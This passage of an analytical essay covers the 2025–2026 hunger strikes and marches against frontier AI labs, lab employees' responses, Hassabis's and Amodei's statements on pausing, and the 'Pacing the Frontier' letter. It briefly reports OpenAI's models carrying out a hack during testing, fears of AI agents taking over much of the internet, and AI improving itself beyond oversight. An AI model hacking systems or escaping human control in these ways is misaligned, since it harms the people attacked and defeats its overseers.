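A company might also release a model that is safe only as long as its safeguards work. Reichstadter told Zhou that if a company released a model able to design biological weapons, people should expect someone to get past the restrictions. Zhou's article mentions a smaller example from the month before, when Anthropic disclosed that criminals had used Claude for large-scale hacking and extortion. The 17 victims included healthcare companies, emergency services and government bodies. That was far from a catastrophe and did Anthropic no obvious commercial harm. The incentive in the employee's argument is much weaker for serious harm like this, which a company can survive, than for a disaster that would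 ruin it.

But the protesters' main reply is that the danger can arise before release. Trazzi often switches between "development" and "release", which may have encouraged the employee to focus on releases. The summary of *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), an essay based on a conversation with him on the fourth day of his fast, mentions only a halt to new model releases. The employee's argument partly addresses that request, but it almost entirely fails to address a request to halt development.

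In the same essay, which Briefly excerpts, Trazzi wrote that "the real danger comes when AI can automate its own research and development". An AI system that could build more powerful successors without human oversight might get out of control inside the company before anyone decided whether to sell it. He gave the same reason for the March 2026 march. According to Futurism, he told reporters that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could lead to human extinction. Reichstadter put the critical moment even earlier, telling Zhou that the decisive breakthrough might be "sitting in the minds of one of these engineers right now".

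Commercial incentives offer little protection here and may make things worse. A system that speeds up research is valuable to a company before it has any customers, and the company may prefer to keep it away from competitors. A company that doesn't run the system then gives up that value.

The July 2026 hack by OpenAI's models, which protesters sang about in Bellevue, happened during testing, so OpenAI could not have prevented it by deciding not to release the models. According to KQED, Anthropic says on its website that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

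The protesters' demands have moved in the same direction. Callender is fasting to demand that Anthropic "stop doing RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Davis reports that the other demands include that the company stop training and developing AI, and that it spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast. A promise from Anthropic never to release a catastrophic model would not meet the demand about self-improvement.

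The safest-lab argument is much better than the opportunity-cost argument. It may well justify some people's jobs, depending on what they do and whether anyone listens to them. The opportunity-cost argument gives a reason to expect companies to avoid disasters in which they recognise the danger in time and have a finished product to withhold, but the strikers mostly feared other kinds.

### Who stops, and whose words get repeated

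These conversations don't establish that many lab employees privately agree with the protesters, because employees who stop to talk to a hunger striker are not typical.

The distortion could be large. In a hypothetical office of 1,000 people, 50 are seriously worried about extinction. If one in five of the worried employees stopped to talk, compared with one in a hundred of the others, the striker would meet ten worried employees and nine or ten who were not worried. About half of the people he talked to would share his fear, although only one in twenty of the staff did. He could report every conversation honestly and still give a badly misleading impression of how many employees were worried.

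Reichstadter had a similar experience with the general public. In an interview on the sixteenth day of his fast, he said he had spoken to hundreds or thousands of people on the street, and many immediately told him AI companies were "going to end up killing us all". Passers-by who already think so have more reason to stop beside a sign about it, so his conversations may overstate how common the view is.

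Protesters then choose which conversations to repeat. Trazzi wanted to show that his strike was having an effect, especially when he was answering people who said it would have none, so a supportive DeepMind employee was more useful evidence than one who said something dull or muttered that he should go home. To their credit, the strikers also repeated two arguments that DeepMind staff gave for carrying on with their work, which the strikers could have kept quiet. That makes it more likely that the employees said something of the kind, though not that the short versions are fair to them. An engineer's five-minute explanation may have included qualifications that a striker left out when retelling it in a sentence.

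These accounts are difficult to check because the employees are anonymous. Anonymity protects them from their employers, and employees would soon stop talking to a protester who published names. But nobody can go back and ask whether the employee who expected extinction works on safety, or still works at DeepMind. The number of employees involved is also uncertain. The two sympathetic employees in Trazzi's post on X may be the same two who gave their reasons for carrying on, so anyone who adds up the separate reports could count some people twice.

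There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because worried employees may be especially keen to avoid being seen talking to protesters. A colleague or manager might ask what they talked about. Even people outside the labs feel some of this pressure. *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal for the July 2026 march, argued that if everyone stayed at home to protect their own standing, nobody would be left to say in public what they believed in private. An employee on the way into the office has more to lose than most of the appeal's intended readers, so some of those who looked away from Reichstadter may have agreed with him more than those who stopped did.

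## Employees who knew the protesters

Some DeepMind staff knew Michaël Trazzi, a hunger striker, well enough that they could have messaged him if they didn't want to be seen talking to him. He belonged to the AI safety community, a network of researchers, funders, friends and online forums concerned with the risk of an AI catastrophe. Its members include both employees of frontier labs and people who picket those labs.

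These people argue on the same websites, mainly LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. When Alexander Turner, a research scientist, left DeepMind in 2026 over Google's deal with the Pentagon, he published *Why I left Google DeepMind* on both sites. He began it with fond memories of the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong.

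### Trazzi's friends at DeepMind

Trazzi had been part of this network for years before his hunger strike outside DeepMind. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, he said he had studied AI to work on making it safe. After a research job at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he moved into media, where his projects included the podcast *The Inside View*. *All of Michaël Trazzi's Comments + Replies*, the Effective Altruism Forum's archive of his posts, includes an invitation to meet him at a conference in Washington to talk about AI governance, and his explanation that he interviewed sceptics to help the safety community and other machine-learning researchers talk to each other. Podcast hosts spend a lot of time asking researchers for interviews, so he had more chances than most campaigners to get to know lab staff.

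He later wrote of "my DeepMind friends" but did not say who they were or when he had met them. He may have first spoken to some of them during the fast.

The archive also contains part of a conversation with Neel Nanda, a senior researcher who led a DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models. In September 2025 two evaluators scored people who make videos about AI safety, and Trazzi objected to his score. Nanda agreed that the evaluators had marked Trazzi's videos too low, but thought 0.9 was far too high a score for how faithfully a TikTok video conveys its message. Trazzi halved his estimates and wrote that Nanda had been right. Trazzi was quoting viewing figures up to 10 September, so the exchange took place at the very end of his fast or soon after it.

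Nanda and Trazzi were discussing TikTok rather than the strike, and one exchange does not show that they were friends. But Nanda was talking to Trazzi in public, as an ordinary member of the same community, at about the time that Nanda's chief executive was not answering Trazzi's letter.

Trazzi's letter reached Demis Hassabis through an intermediary, who may have been a friend at DeepMind, a journalist or someone else who knew Hassabis. Trazzi got no reply. Guido Reichstadter, by contrast, had to leave his letter with the guard in Anthropic's lobby.

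Turner had little more success from inside the company. In February 2026 he emailed Hassabis and two other Google executives, asking Google to stop working with US immigration enforcement, and none of them answered. Hassabis later passed Turner's 25-page proposal for the terms of a Pentagon contract to senior policy staff. According to Turner, it went no further before Google signed a deal.

People in the community also tried to talk Trazzi out of the strike. One of them, who spoke to him in person beforehand, later wrote that the logic did not work because DeepMind should ignore him if he was unwilling to die, and should ignore him even if he did die. The same person argued that his death would make the world worse, since he could contribute more alive. By this account, Trazzi answered that others might join, and Denys Sheremet did.

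That answer does not resolve his dilemma, since a company that can ignore one person fasting for a few weeks can probably ignore two. But the dilemma depends on seeing the fast as a threat to Hassabis. It is much weaker if Trazzi mainly wanted to get DeepMind's staff talking, because they might listen to someone who plainly meant to survive.

### What the documentary did

Trazzi released his documentary about the strike on 8 January 2026. He also gave the fullest account of how DeepMind's staff received it, in a report to his backers on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. The film cost about $13,500, of which Manifund and a private donor paid about $4,500. It had 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of viewing. He thought its main effect came a couple of weeks after release, when Hassabis said at Davos that he would pause if everyone else did.

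Trazzi knew what Hassabis had said, and had received "many comments" from his DeepMind friends after publishing the film. He only assumed, and wrote "I assume", that people had watched the film inside DeepMind and that it had put pressure on Hassabis or had led a journalist to ask him the question.

The comments are good evidence that some of Trazzi's friends had seen the film, or at least knew about it. They are much weaker evidence that it spread through the company, because a film-maker's friends tend to watch his films wherever they work. Trazzi did not say whether his friends had praised the film, argued with it or shown it to colleagues. The viewing figures don't show whether it spread there either. The average was less than two minutes per view for a 22-minute film, and 100 DeepMind employees watching to the end would account for only about 37 of the 2,600 hours.

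The connection to Hassabis is even weaker. The World Economic Forum meets at Davos every January, and reporters question AI executives there, so any film released early that month would have come out shortly before. Trazzi's two explanations also differ in how much friendships between employees and protesters mattered. They mattered a great deal if employees raised the pledge with Hassabis. But if a journalist had seen the film, or had just read about the strike in The Verge, DeepMind's staff need not have done anything.

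Trazzi was also reporting results to people who had helped pay for the film, so he had a reason to prefer the more impressive explanation. No DeepMind employee seems to have said publicly that they watched the film or discussed it at work. Trazzi's guess may still be right, since Hassabis's remark was close to the statement Trazzi had sought by fasting.

### Reichstadter's different circle

Reichstadter had come to AI from other protest movements. He told Zhou that he had put a 20-year career in the jewellery business on hold and moved to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people about advanced AI. Besides his climate fast in Miami that year, he slept on top of the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge in Washington, as Dawson reported in *Father atop a DC bridge to protest Supreme Court*. He was protesting against the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion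 rights.

Washingtonian's *DC's "Bridge Guy" Speaks!* (2026) reports that he never expected to be back on the bridge. He climbed it again in May 2026, in what the Associated Press's *Protester comes down from atop Washington bridge ending 5-day stand against AI* (2026) describes as a stand against both AI and the war in Iran.

Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who was with Guido Reichstadter outside Anthropic, told The San Francisco Standard that she had become concerned about AI only about three months earlier, after meeting him and other activists at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, Reichstadter cited as a model the civil rights movement's Birmingham campaign, in which the authorities arrested thousands of schoolchildren. When discussing why Eliezer Yudkowsky was not also on hunger strike, he said that people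 "can find many different reasons not to do things".

Reichstadter was in contact with people in the community. His interviewer posted their conversation on LessWrong, and Mikhail Samin, the strikes' most persistent critic, had talked to him before the fast but wasn't convinced that he had a workable plan. A harsher commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* thought the fast looked closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter *AI #133* that, given Trazzi's beliefs, he liked Trazzi's request a lot, both symbolically and practically.

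Trazzi also seems to have had more contact with staff than Reichstadter did, though he had expected the opposite. Mowshowitz relays Trazzi's report of four good conversations with DeepMind employees, including David Silver, within about a week, while another account of Trazzi's posts mentions three. Reichstadter spent 30 days outside Anthropic, and only one employee is reported to have shared some of his fears.

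The difference may be due to weaker ties, or to Reichstadter's more drastic demand and his part in the blockades of OpenAI. Part of it may also be in what each man reported, since Trazzi makes media for a living and posted about his conversations during the strike.

*Mikhail Samin's Shortform* suggests another possible reason. Samin wrote that dozens of people work on making Anthropic's models more capable because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, though they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or DeepMind. If he is right, many of them have probably had this argument with friends already and would have little reason to have it again with a stranger on the pavement.

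Few personal links between protesters and staff at Anthropic or OpenAI are on record. Jacob Coxon had the clearest link. He had left Anthropic two months before he joined the protest at its door in November 2026, so some of the staff inside were presumably his former colleagues. The QuitGPT organiser in the robot mask knew people at the big AI companies, but the published account does not identify them.

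Such links could easily exist without anyone writing about them. Samin alleges that Anthropic's representatives argued against government rules that would make safety policies compulsory. He will not say where this happened, because that would reveal his source.

### Whether sympathy changed anything

Samin doubted that sympathetic DeepMind employees would do anything differently because of the strike. They had presumably been just as worried the week before and had gone to work anyway.

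Silver's next move fits this objection. That January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver was leaving to found his own AI startup. Any sympathy he had felt for Trazzi did not deter him from starting another AI company within five months. But he is only one person, and he may never have been more than vaguely sympathetic.

Samin's one concession was that worried employees might raise the strike with colleagues, which is much of what Trazzi was hoping for. He needed DeepMind researchers who already thought AI was dangerous to find out how many of their colleagues agreed, and then to press Hassabis together. Someone who believes they are alone in wanting a pause has good reason to keep quiet, but a hunger strike at the entrance gives them an excuse to bring it up.

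In another online discussion, a participant made a related case for trying to change the labs before trying to change policy organisations. The participant argued that people in policy can dismiss the danger by saying the labs would behave differently if they believed in it, but lab staff can't easily say that about themselves. The participant hoped that "nobody should be doing this, not even us" could become acceptable to say inside a lab, and eventually for its leaders to say too. Someone else shared this aim but recommended methods other than speaking out publicly, which could threaten a lab's reputation and meet resistance.

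Turner's campaign against the Pentagon deal is the best evidence of what discussion can achieve at DeepMind. In February 2026 he posted a message in a staff channel urging Google to stand with Anthropic, which was resisting the Pentagon's terms. The message drew more than 125 heart reactions, and he then privately contacted people who had reacted. Within a day or two, he and a few friends had collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

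Google signed a deal anyway, which supports Samin's side of the argument. Earlier that year, Turner had thought that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, but might listen if about ten people who were hard to replace were ready to leave. If he was right, the number of employees who sympathised with Trazzi matters less than who they were and whether they were prepared to risk anything.

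No comparable petition for Trazzi's pledge is known, though it would have needed only one sentence. A petition would support his account, as would a named employee who had raised the pledge with Hassabis, or internal messages from before the Davos remark that mentioned the strike or the film and asked for the pledge. Samin's view would look stronger if the employees who spoke to Trazzi said they had mentioned it to nobody and carried on as before, or if Hassabis had offered a conditional pause before the strike began. The journalist who questioned Hassabis at Davos is probably the easiest person to ask, and could say where the question came from.

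## What executives and employees said in public

Hassabis's reply to the journalist, Emily Chang of Bloomberg, in January 2026 is probably the closest the head of a frontier lab has come to granting a hunger striker's request. By September, Altman and Amodei had also called for slower AI development, and more than a thousand lab employees had signed a letter about it. The reasons they gave were mostly things AI systems had begun to do, and they proposed much less than the protesters wanted.

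### Hassabis's answer at Davos

Chang asked Hassabis to imagine that all the other big AI companies were willing to pause developing bigger models, partly "to give regulation time to catch up". "Would you advocate for that?" she asked. Hassabis replied, "I think so." The writer Robert Wright quoted the exchange in his newsletter that week, and the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the passage.

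Hassabis then said he had always dreamed that, as artificial general intelligence (AGI) came close, the best researchers would take the final steps together at an international institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Philosophers, social scientists and economists would help decide what people wanted from the technology. This is a plan for building AGI jointly and with more care. It might involve a pause, but protesters who want a permanent ban would reject it because it ends with AGI being built.

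He said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees" on some minimum standards. He added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

Trazzi had asked for a firmer commitment. Under the pledge in the statement that Remmelt reposted, DeepMind itself would have to halt once its major rivals agreed to. Chang asked Hassabis only what he would advocate, and he did not say what DeepMind would do. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose leaders could reject his advice. His condition was also harder to meet because it required the whole world's agreement. A country with no major AI company could not hold up the halt that Trazzi proposed, but it could arguably hold up a worldwide one.

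Trazzi slightly overstated Hassabis's position when he told his backers that Hassabis had said he would pause if everyone else did. But Hassabis did accept much of the principle behind the pledge. He told Chang that the obstacle was the lack of international agreement, and did not say that a pause was a bad idea.

Wright reported that AI safety advocates gave Hassabis an "online ovation". He thought this was more than the answer deserved, because it was easy to say when nobody expects the other companies to agree any time soon. He is right, but the same is true of the pledge, which one participant in the debate over the strike had praised for requiring so little of DeepMind. Trazzi had deliberately picked a request that was easy to grant, but granting such a request is weak evidence of what an executive would do if a request required a real sacrifice.

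Trazzi suspects that his documentary, released about two weeks before the exchange, had some influence on it. The timing is consistent with that, but Hassabis had been thinking about pauses for years. On DeepMind's podcast in 2022, he talked about pausing as AGI approached so that researchers could study their systems closely and perhaps "prove things mathematically" about them. He did not make clear whether DeepMind would pause alone or with others, so this was not quite a conditional pause pledge. Even so, given these views, he could have given Chang a mild yes without the hunger strike.

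The wording of Chang's question doesn't suggest that she got it from Trazzi either, since she spoke of regulation and social adjustment and he had spoken of extinction. Any reporter who has heard AI executives blame the race on their rivals might think to ask what they would do if the rivals stopped.

In another interview, Hassabis argued that a moratorium could make things worse. If AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, he said, a programmer in a garage might have a home computer with the power of a data centre when research resumed. Safety would then depend on "random actors" rather than on today's few leading ones, who all know each other. This is a good argument against a pause that has a fixed end and puts no limits on chips, but it is much weaker against one that also restricts chip production or lasts until researchers know how to control the systems. Trazzi's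 one-sentence pledge covered neither point, so Hassabis could have given the letter a substantial reply.

By July 2026 Hassabis was promoting a US-led standards body for AI, modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under federal supervision. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that labs would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. He wanted it running before the end of the year. He plainly thought time was short, since *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* relates his view that humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity", the point at which technological change outruns human understanding.

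Outside testing would be better than letting each lab judge its own models. But the body's inspectors would see a model near the end of its development, too late to address the dangers the strikers feared most.

On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described a major restructuring after model delays and several high-profile departures. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said the changes would accelerate work on AGI. Hassabis's "I think so" in January was a personal opinion and does not bind Kavukcuoglu.

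### Altman and Amodei on slowing down

Altman attributed his change of tone to the July 2026 hack by OpenAI's models, not to the protests. He described the hack as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls him a leading proponent of AI acceleration, but on 29 July he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development. He thought pacing it was "in everyone's interest".

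Altman also said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Since 2023, protesters had wanted OpenAI to stop, and it did stop at least some of its training for a time, without waiting for any other lab. This shows that a lab can pause on its own when its systems have visibly gone wrong, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI could have paused for long, because a company can make up a few lost days or weeks much more easily than a lost year.

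On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. It disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. Amodei personally called for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. Hassabis also backed the call. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

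Once one lab leader had gone first, the labs' leaders publicly agreed within a day on a proposal weaker than a halt. Getting an executive to go first was therefore a more sensible aim than it looked during the 2025 hunger strikes, when critics of Trazzi's pledge assumed the other companies would never agree to halt. The critics may still be right about a halt.

The proposal was a good deal weaker. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, so that they had time to make them safe and outsiders had time to check. His plan had three steps:

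- Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

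Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

The first reason is very close to the one Trazzi gave for the march on Anthropic that spring, according to Futurism. By September Amodei wrote that companies should pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". The two men had come to agree on the danger but not on the remedy. Their agreement doesn't show that the march influenced Amodei, since Anthropic was watching Claude take over its programming, which was more direct evidence than anything protesters could offer.

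Amodei did discuss the early campaign for a pause, but only to say it had been mistaken. He linked to the March 2023 open letter from which PauseAI took its name and wrote that the idea "made little sense back then", because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thought today's models were much more revealing and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

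Amodei has a point about laboratory research, since a year's delay in 2023 would have left researchers with only weak models to study. But governments could have used that year to work out how to verify an agreement between labs, and campaigners could have built support for one. In 2026 Amodei himself was urgently asking for those same arrangements. His argument shows that a pause would have been less useful in 2023 than it is now, but it doesn't show that a pause made little sense then.

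He was firmer in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons, which bear differently on the protesters' various demands:

1. Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.
2. AI will bring great benefits.
3. It is possible to build AI safely.

Concern about authoritarian states is a serious objection to Reichstadter's demand that Anthropic stop at once. It is a much weaker objection to the conditional pledge Trazzi wanted, because he asked a lab to halt only if all the other major companies agreed to halt too. Amodei might say that they never will, but that would only suggest the pledge would have no effect, without settling whether a lab should make it.

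The benefits are a better reason to oppose even a universal pause. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay could mean many more deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. On these made-up but not absurd assumptions, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and the possibility that a pause would let someone more reckless take the lead, which would weaken it.

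Someone who believes a year or two extra could "greatly reduce" the risk should find that threshold easy to reach. Amodei would presumably reply that slowing down gets most of the safety and gives up fewer of the benefits. He may be right, but then he and the protesters disagree about how much delay is justified, and "undesirable" is too strong a word for that disagreement.

Amodei followed the claim that AI can be built safely with a promise in brackets that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise. Taken literally, this goes further than what Trazzi asked of Hassabis, since Anthropic would stop whatever its competitors did. It is also much harder to check, because only Anthropic's leaders know what they believe, while anyone can see whether the other labs have agreed to halt. Amodei did not say in that passage what would change their minds.

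Amodei's proposed legislation comes closest to the protesters' demands on recursive self-improvement. He wanted risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, along with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One such limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The people who sat down against Anthropic's front door that month wanted a ban, so a wait would not satisfy them, but it would legally restrict the activity they were protesting against.

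In the same essay, Amodei gave something like the explanation Reichstadter had fasted for a year earlier, when he wanted to hear what right Amodei had to endanger other people's lives. Amodei wrote that some people imagine AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and he called this the wrong way to see it. He argued that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. In his view, a careful company at the front can push the others to adopt better practices because job candidates and customers reward carefulness, so Anthropic lowers the total risk by existing. He cited his experience of recruitment, saying that when candidates told rival companies they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always became much more interested in it.

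This is the argument that a DeepMind employee reportedly gave the London strikers for staying at the most careful lab, and it has the same weak point. Amodei acknowledged that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He judged that Anthropic's record vindicated its strategy overall, but he was not neutral. Even if he were right that Anthropic makes everyone safer, that would answer a slightly different question from Reichstadter's, which was about who gave Amodei permission. Amodei had written in September that society must have a say in how people use the technology, while Reichstadter wanted society to have a say in whether companies build it.

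### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Named employees have said very little in public about the hunger strikes or the marches. Far more have spoken under their own names about slowing AI down, most of them in a letter published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hack and 17 days after the second San Francisco march.

"Pacing the Frontier", a signed statement, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

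SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the open letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at DeepMind. The list of prominent signatories in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) includes neither Altman nor Hassabis.

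Mowshowitz also passed on a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Lab | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn is an unreliable record of who works at each lab, and Trask did the count on the first day. The figures also don't distinguish employees who disagreed from those who were on holiday, had not heard of the letter or work in sales. But the order of the labs fits Trazzi's argument that Anthropic's staff cared more about safety and so made a better audience for a hunger strike.

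The signatories and the protesters both feared automated AI research, and both thought that competition kept the labs from slowing down. But the signatories did not ask any company to change its pace. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of them and "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party to support it.

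| Who | What they called for | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter, September 2025 | Anthropic stops at once and works to end the race | None |
| Trazzi, September 2025 | DeepMind promises to halt frontier development | All other major AI companies agree to halt |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | He would probably advocate a pause | Other companies are willing, and the world agrees on minimum standards |
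| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government backs work on tools for slowing down | None, but nobody has to slow down yet |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Labs improve their models more slowly | Mostly agreement between companies and governments |

The letter's signatories were filling a gap in Trazzi's pledge, which never specified how anyone would verify that all the labs had stopped. A lab that signed the pledge might carry on because it suspected a rival of training models in secret. If governments had good ways of checking, the pledge would be much easier to keep, so a protester could support the letter without giving up anything. But the signatories set no deadline and named no event that should trigger a slowdown, so a government could work on verification tools for years while the labs carried on.

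Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. Its first sentence includes the caveat that a much better future with AI "is not guaranteed". Soares said experts actually disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it that way. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that hack other companies or machines that replace humanity, and that readers would probably assume the milder danger.

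Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous and defended it as deliberate. People could sign if they thought it was right to prepare, even if they thought it was too early to slow down or held a different view of the danger. He believed a blunter letter would have lost signatures, and he was probably right. But because people could sign for many different reasons, a signature is weak evidence of what any of the 1,200 signatories thinks, including whether they support the marches.

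An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy was proud to have signed the letter but was "not in favor of stopping". Addressing followers who want faster progress, the employee promised to fight against a permanent pause. The employee also called the letter the first of its kind that seemed reasonable, because it asked the government for something the labs could not do alone. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

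Others at OpenAI expressed views closer to the protesters'. Leo Gao described a "deadly race" towards a runaway process of AI improving AI, and wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Micah Carroll thought that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Carroll wanted the world to be able to impose such a ban, which is very close to Stop AI's demand for the ban itself. Wildeford's summary was therefore too sweeping for at least a few of the signatories. Geoff Penington said he used to wish that it were easier to find big improvements in training, but now "I kind of wish it was harder".

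At DeepMind, a safety researcher who gave the name Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". Neel Nanda, who had argued with Trazzi about TikTok scores around the time of the fast, also signed. Nanda thought that having the option to change pace was obviously good, and was glad that people at different labs agreed.

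OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, so the signatures are not evidence of dissent. Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive. Carroll showed some courage in mentioning an indefinite ban, but most signatories risked little at work, and their signatures don't show whether they would oppose an employer that wanted to go faster. DeepMind's staff may have had less protection, since Mowshowitz mentions no endorsement from Google. That could help to explain why they signed at a lower rate, though many other factors could too.

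During the strikes, Samin had suggested that protesters ask the labs to call on the government to stop everyone. In July, the labs' employees made a more cautious appeal. They asked the government to prepare but did not call for a stop.

### When staff asked their own companies to refuse

Earlier in 2026, employees had made more direct demands of their companies in an open letter. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had turned down. In the letter, titled "We Will Not Be Divided", nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist the military's pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

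This was much closer in form to what the hunger strikers wanted from staff. The signatories addressed their own managers about an upcoming decision and asked them to give up business that a rival might take. It was also somewhat like a small conditional pledge. If both companies refused, neither would lose the contract to the other, which is presumably why employees of the two signed together. It attracted nearly as many signatures as "Pacing the Frontier" did on its first day, although it drew on two companies instead of a whole industry and had no chief executive's signature to help it.

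The comparison suggests that lab employees are willing to object collectively when they think a particular decision is wrong, but most have not yet seen continuing without a pause as such a decision. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are familiar wrongs with identifiable victims. Refusing one contract would also not affect the rest of an engineer's work, while a halt to frontier development would end many of the signatories' own projects.

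Both companies made deals with the Pentagon despite objections, including Turner's objections to Google's deal. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* notes that Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that nothing like this deal would happen.

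## Guards, police, courts and lockdowns

OpenAI and Anthropic could ignore a letter or a picket, but not people sitting against their front doors. In the best-documented case, in February 2025, OpenAI called the police. It had no control over much of what followed, because officers decided whom to arrest, prosecutors chose the charges and judges set the sentences. A protester's jail term is therefore weaker evidence of a lab's attitude than the lab's decision to call the police.

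### The February 2025 blockade

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were already facing charges over Stop AI's 2024 blockades when they returned to OpenAI's headquarters on 22 February 2025. Accounts of that day differ enough to suggest two separate actions. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* describes a chain on the front doors. Simon and Council (2025), in *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr*, mention no chain that day and write that police arrested three people who refused to move from OpenAI's property to the pavement. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, reports that three members chained themselves to the doors the previous year to keep employees from getting to work.

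The protesters almost certainly chained the doors and refused to move during the same action. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) says prosecutors presented evidence of both at a later trial. OpenAI called 911 and asked for the protesters to be removed. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, the officers cited them. Levy may have been thinking of one of the 2024 blockades, or confused them with this one. In February the protesters chained the doors, not themselves, and the offices were closed, so there were few employees to keep out.

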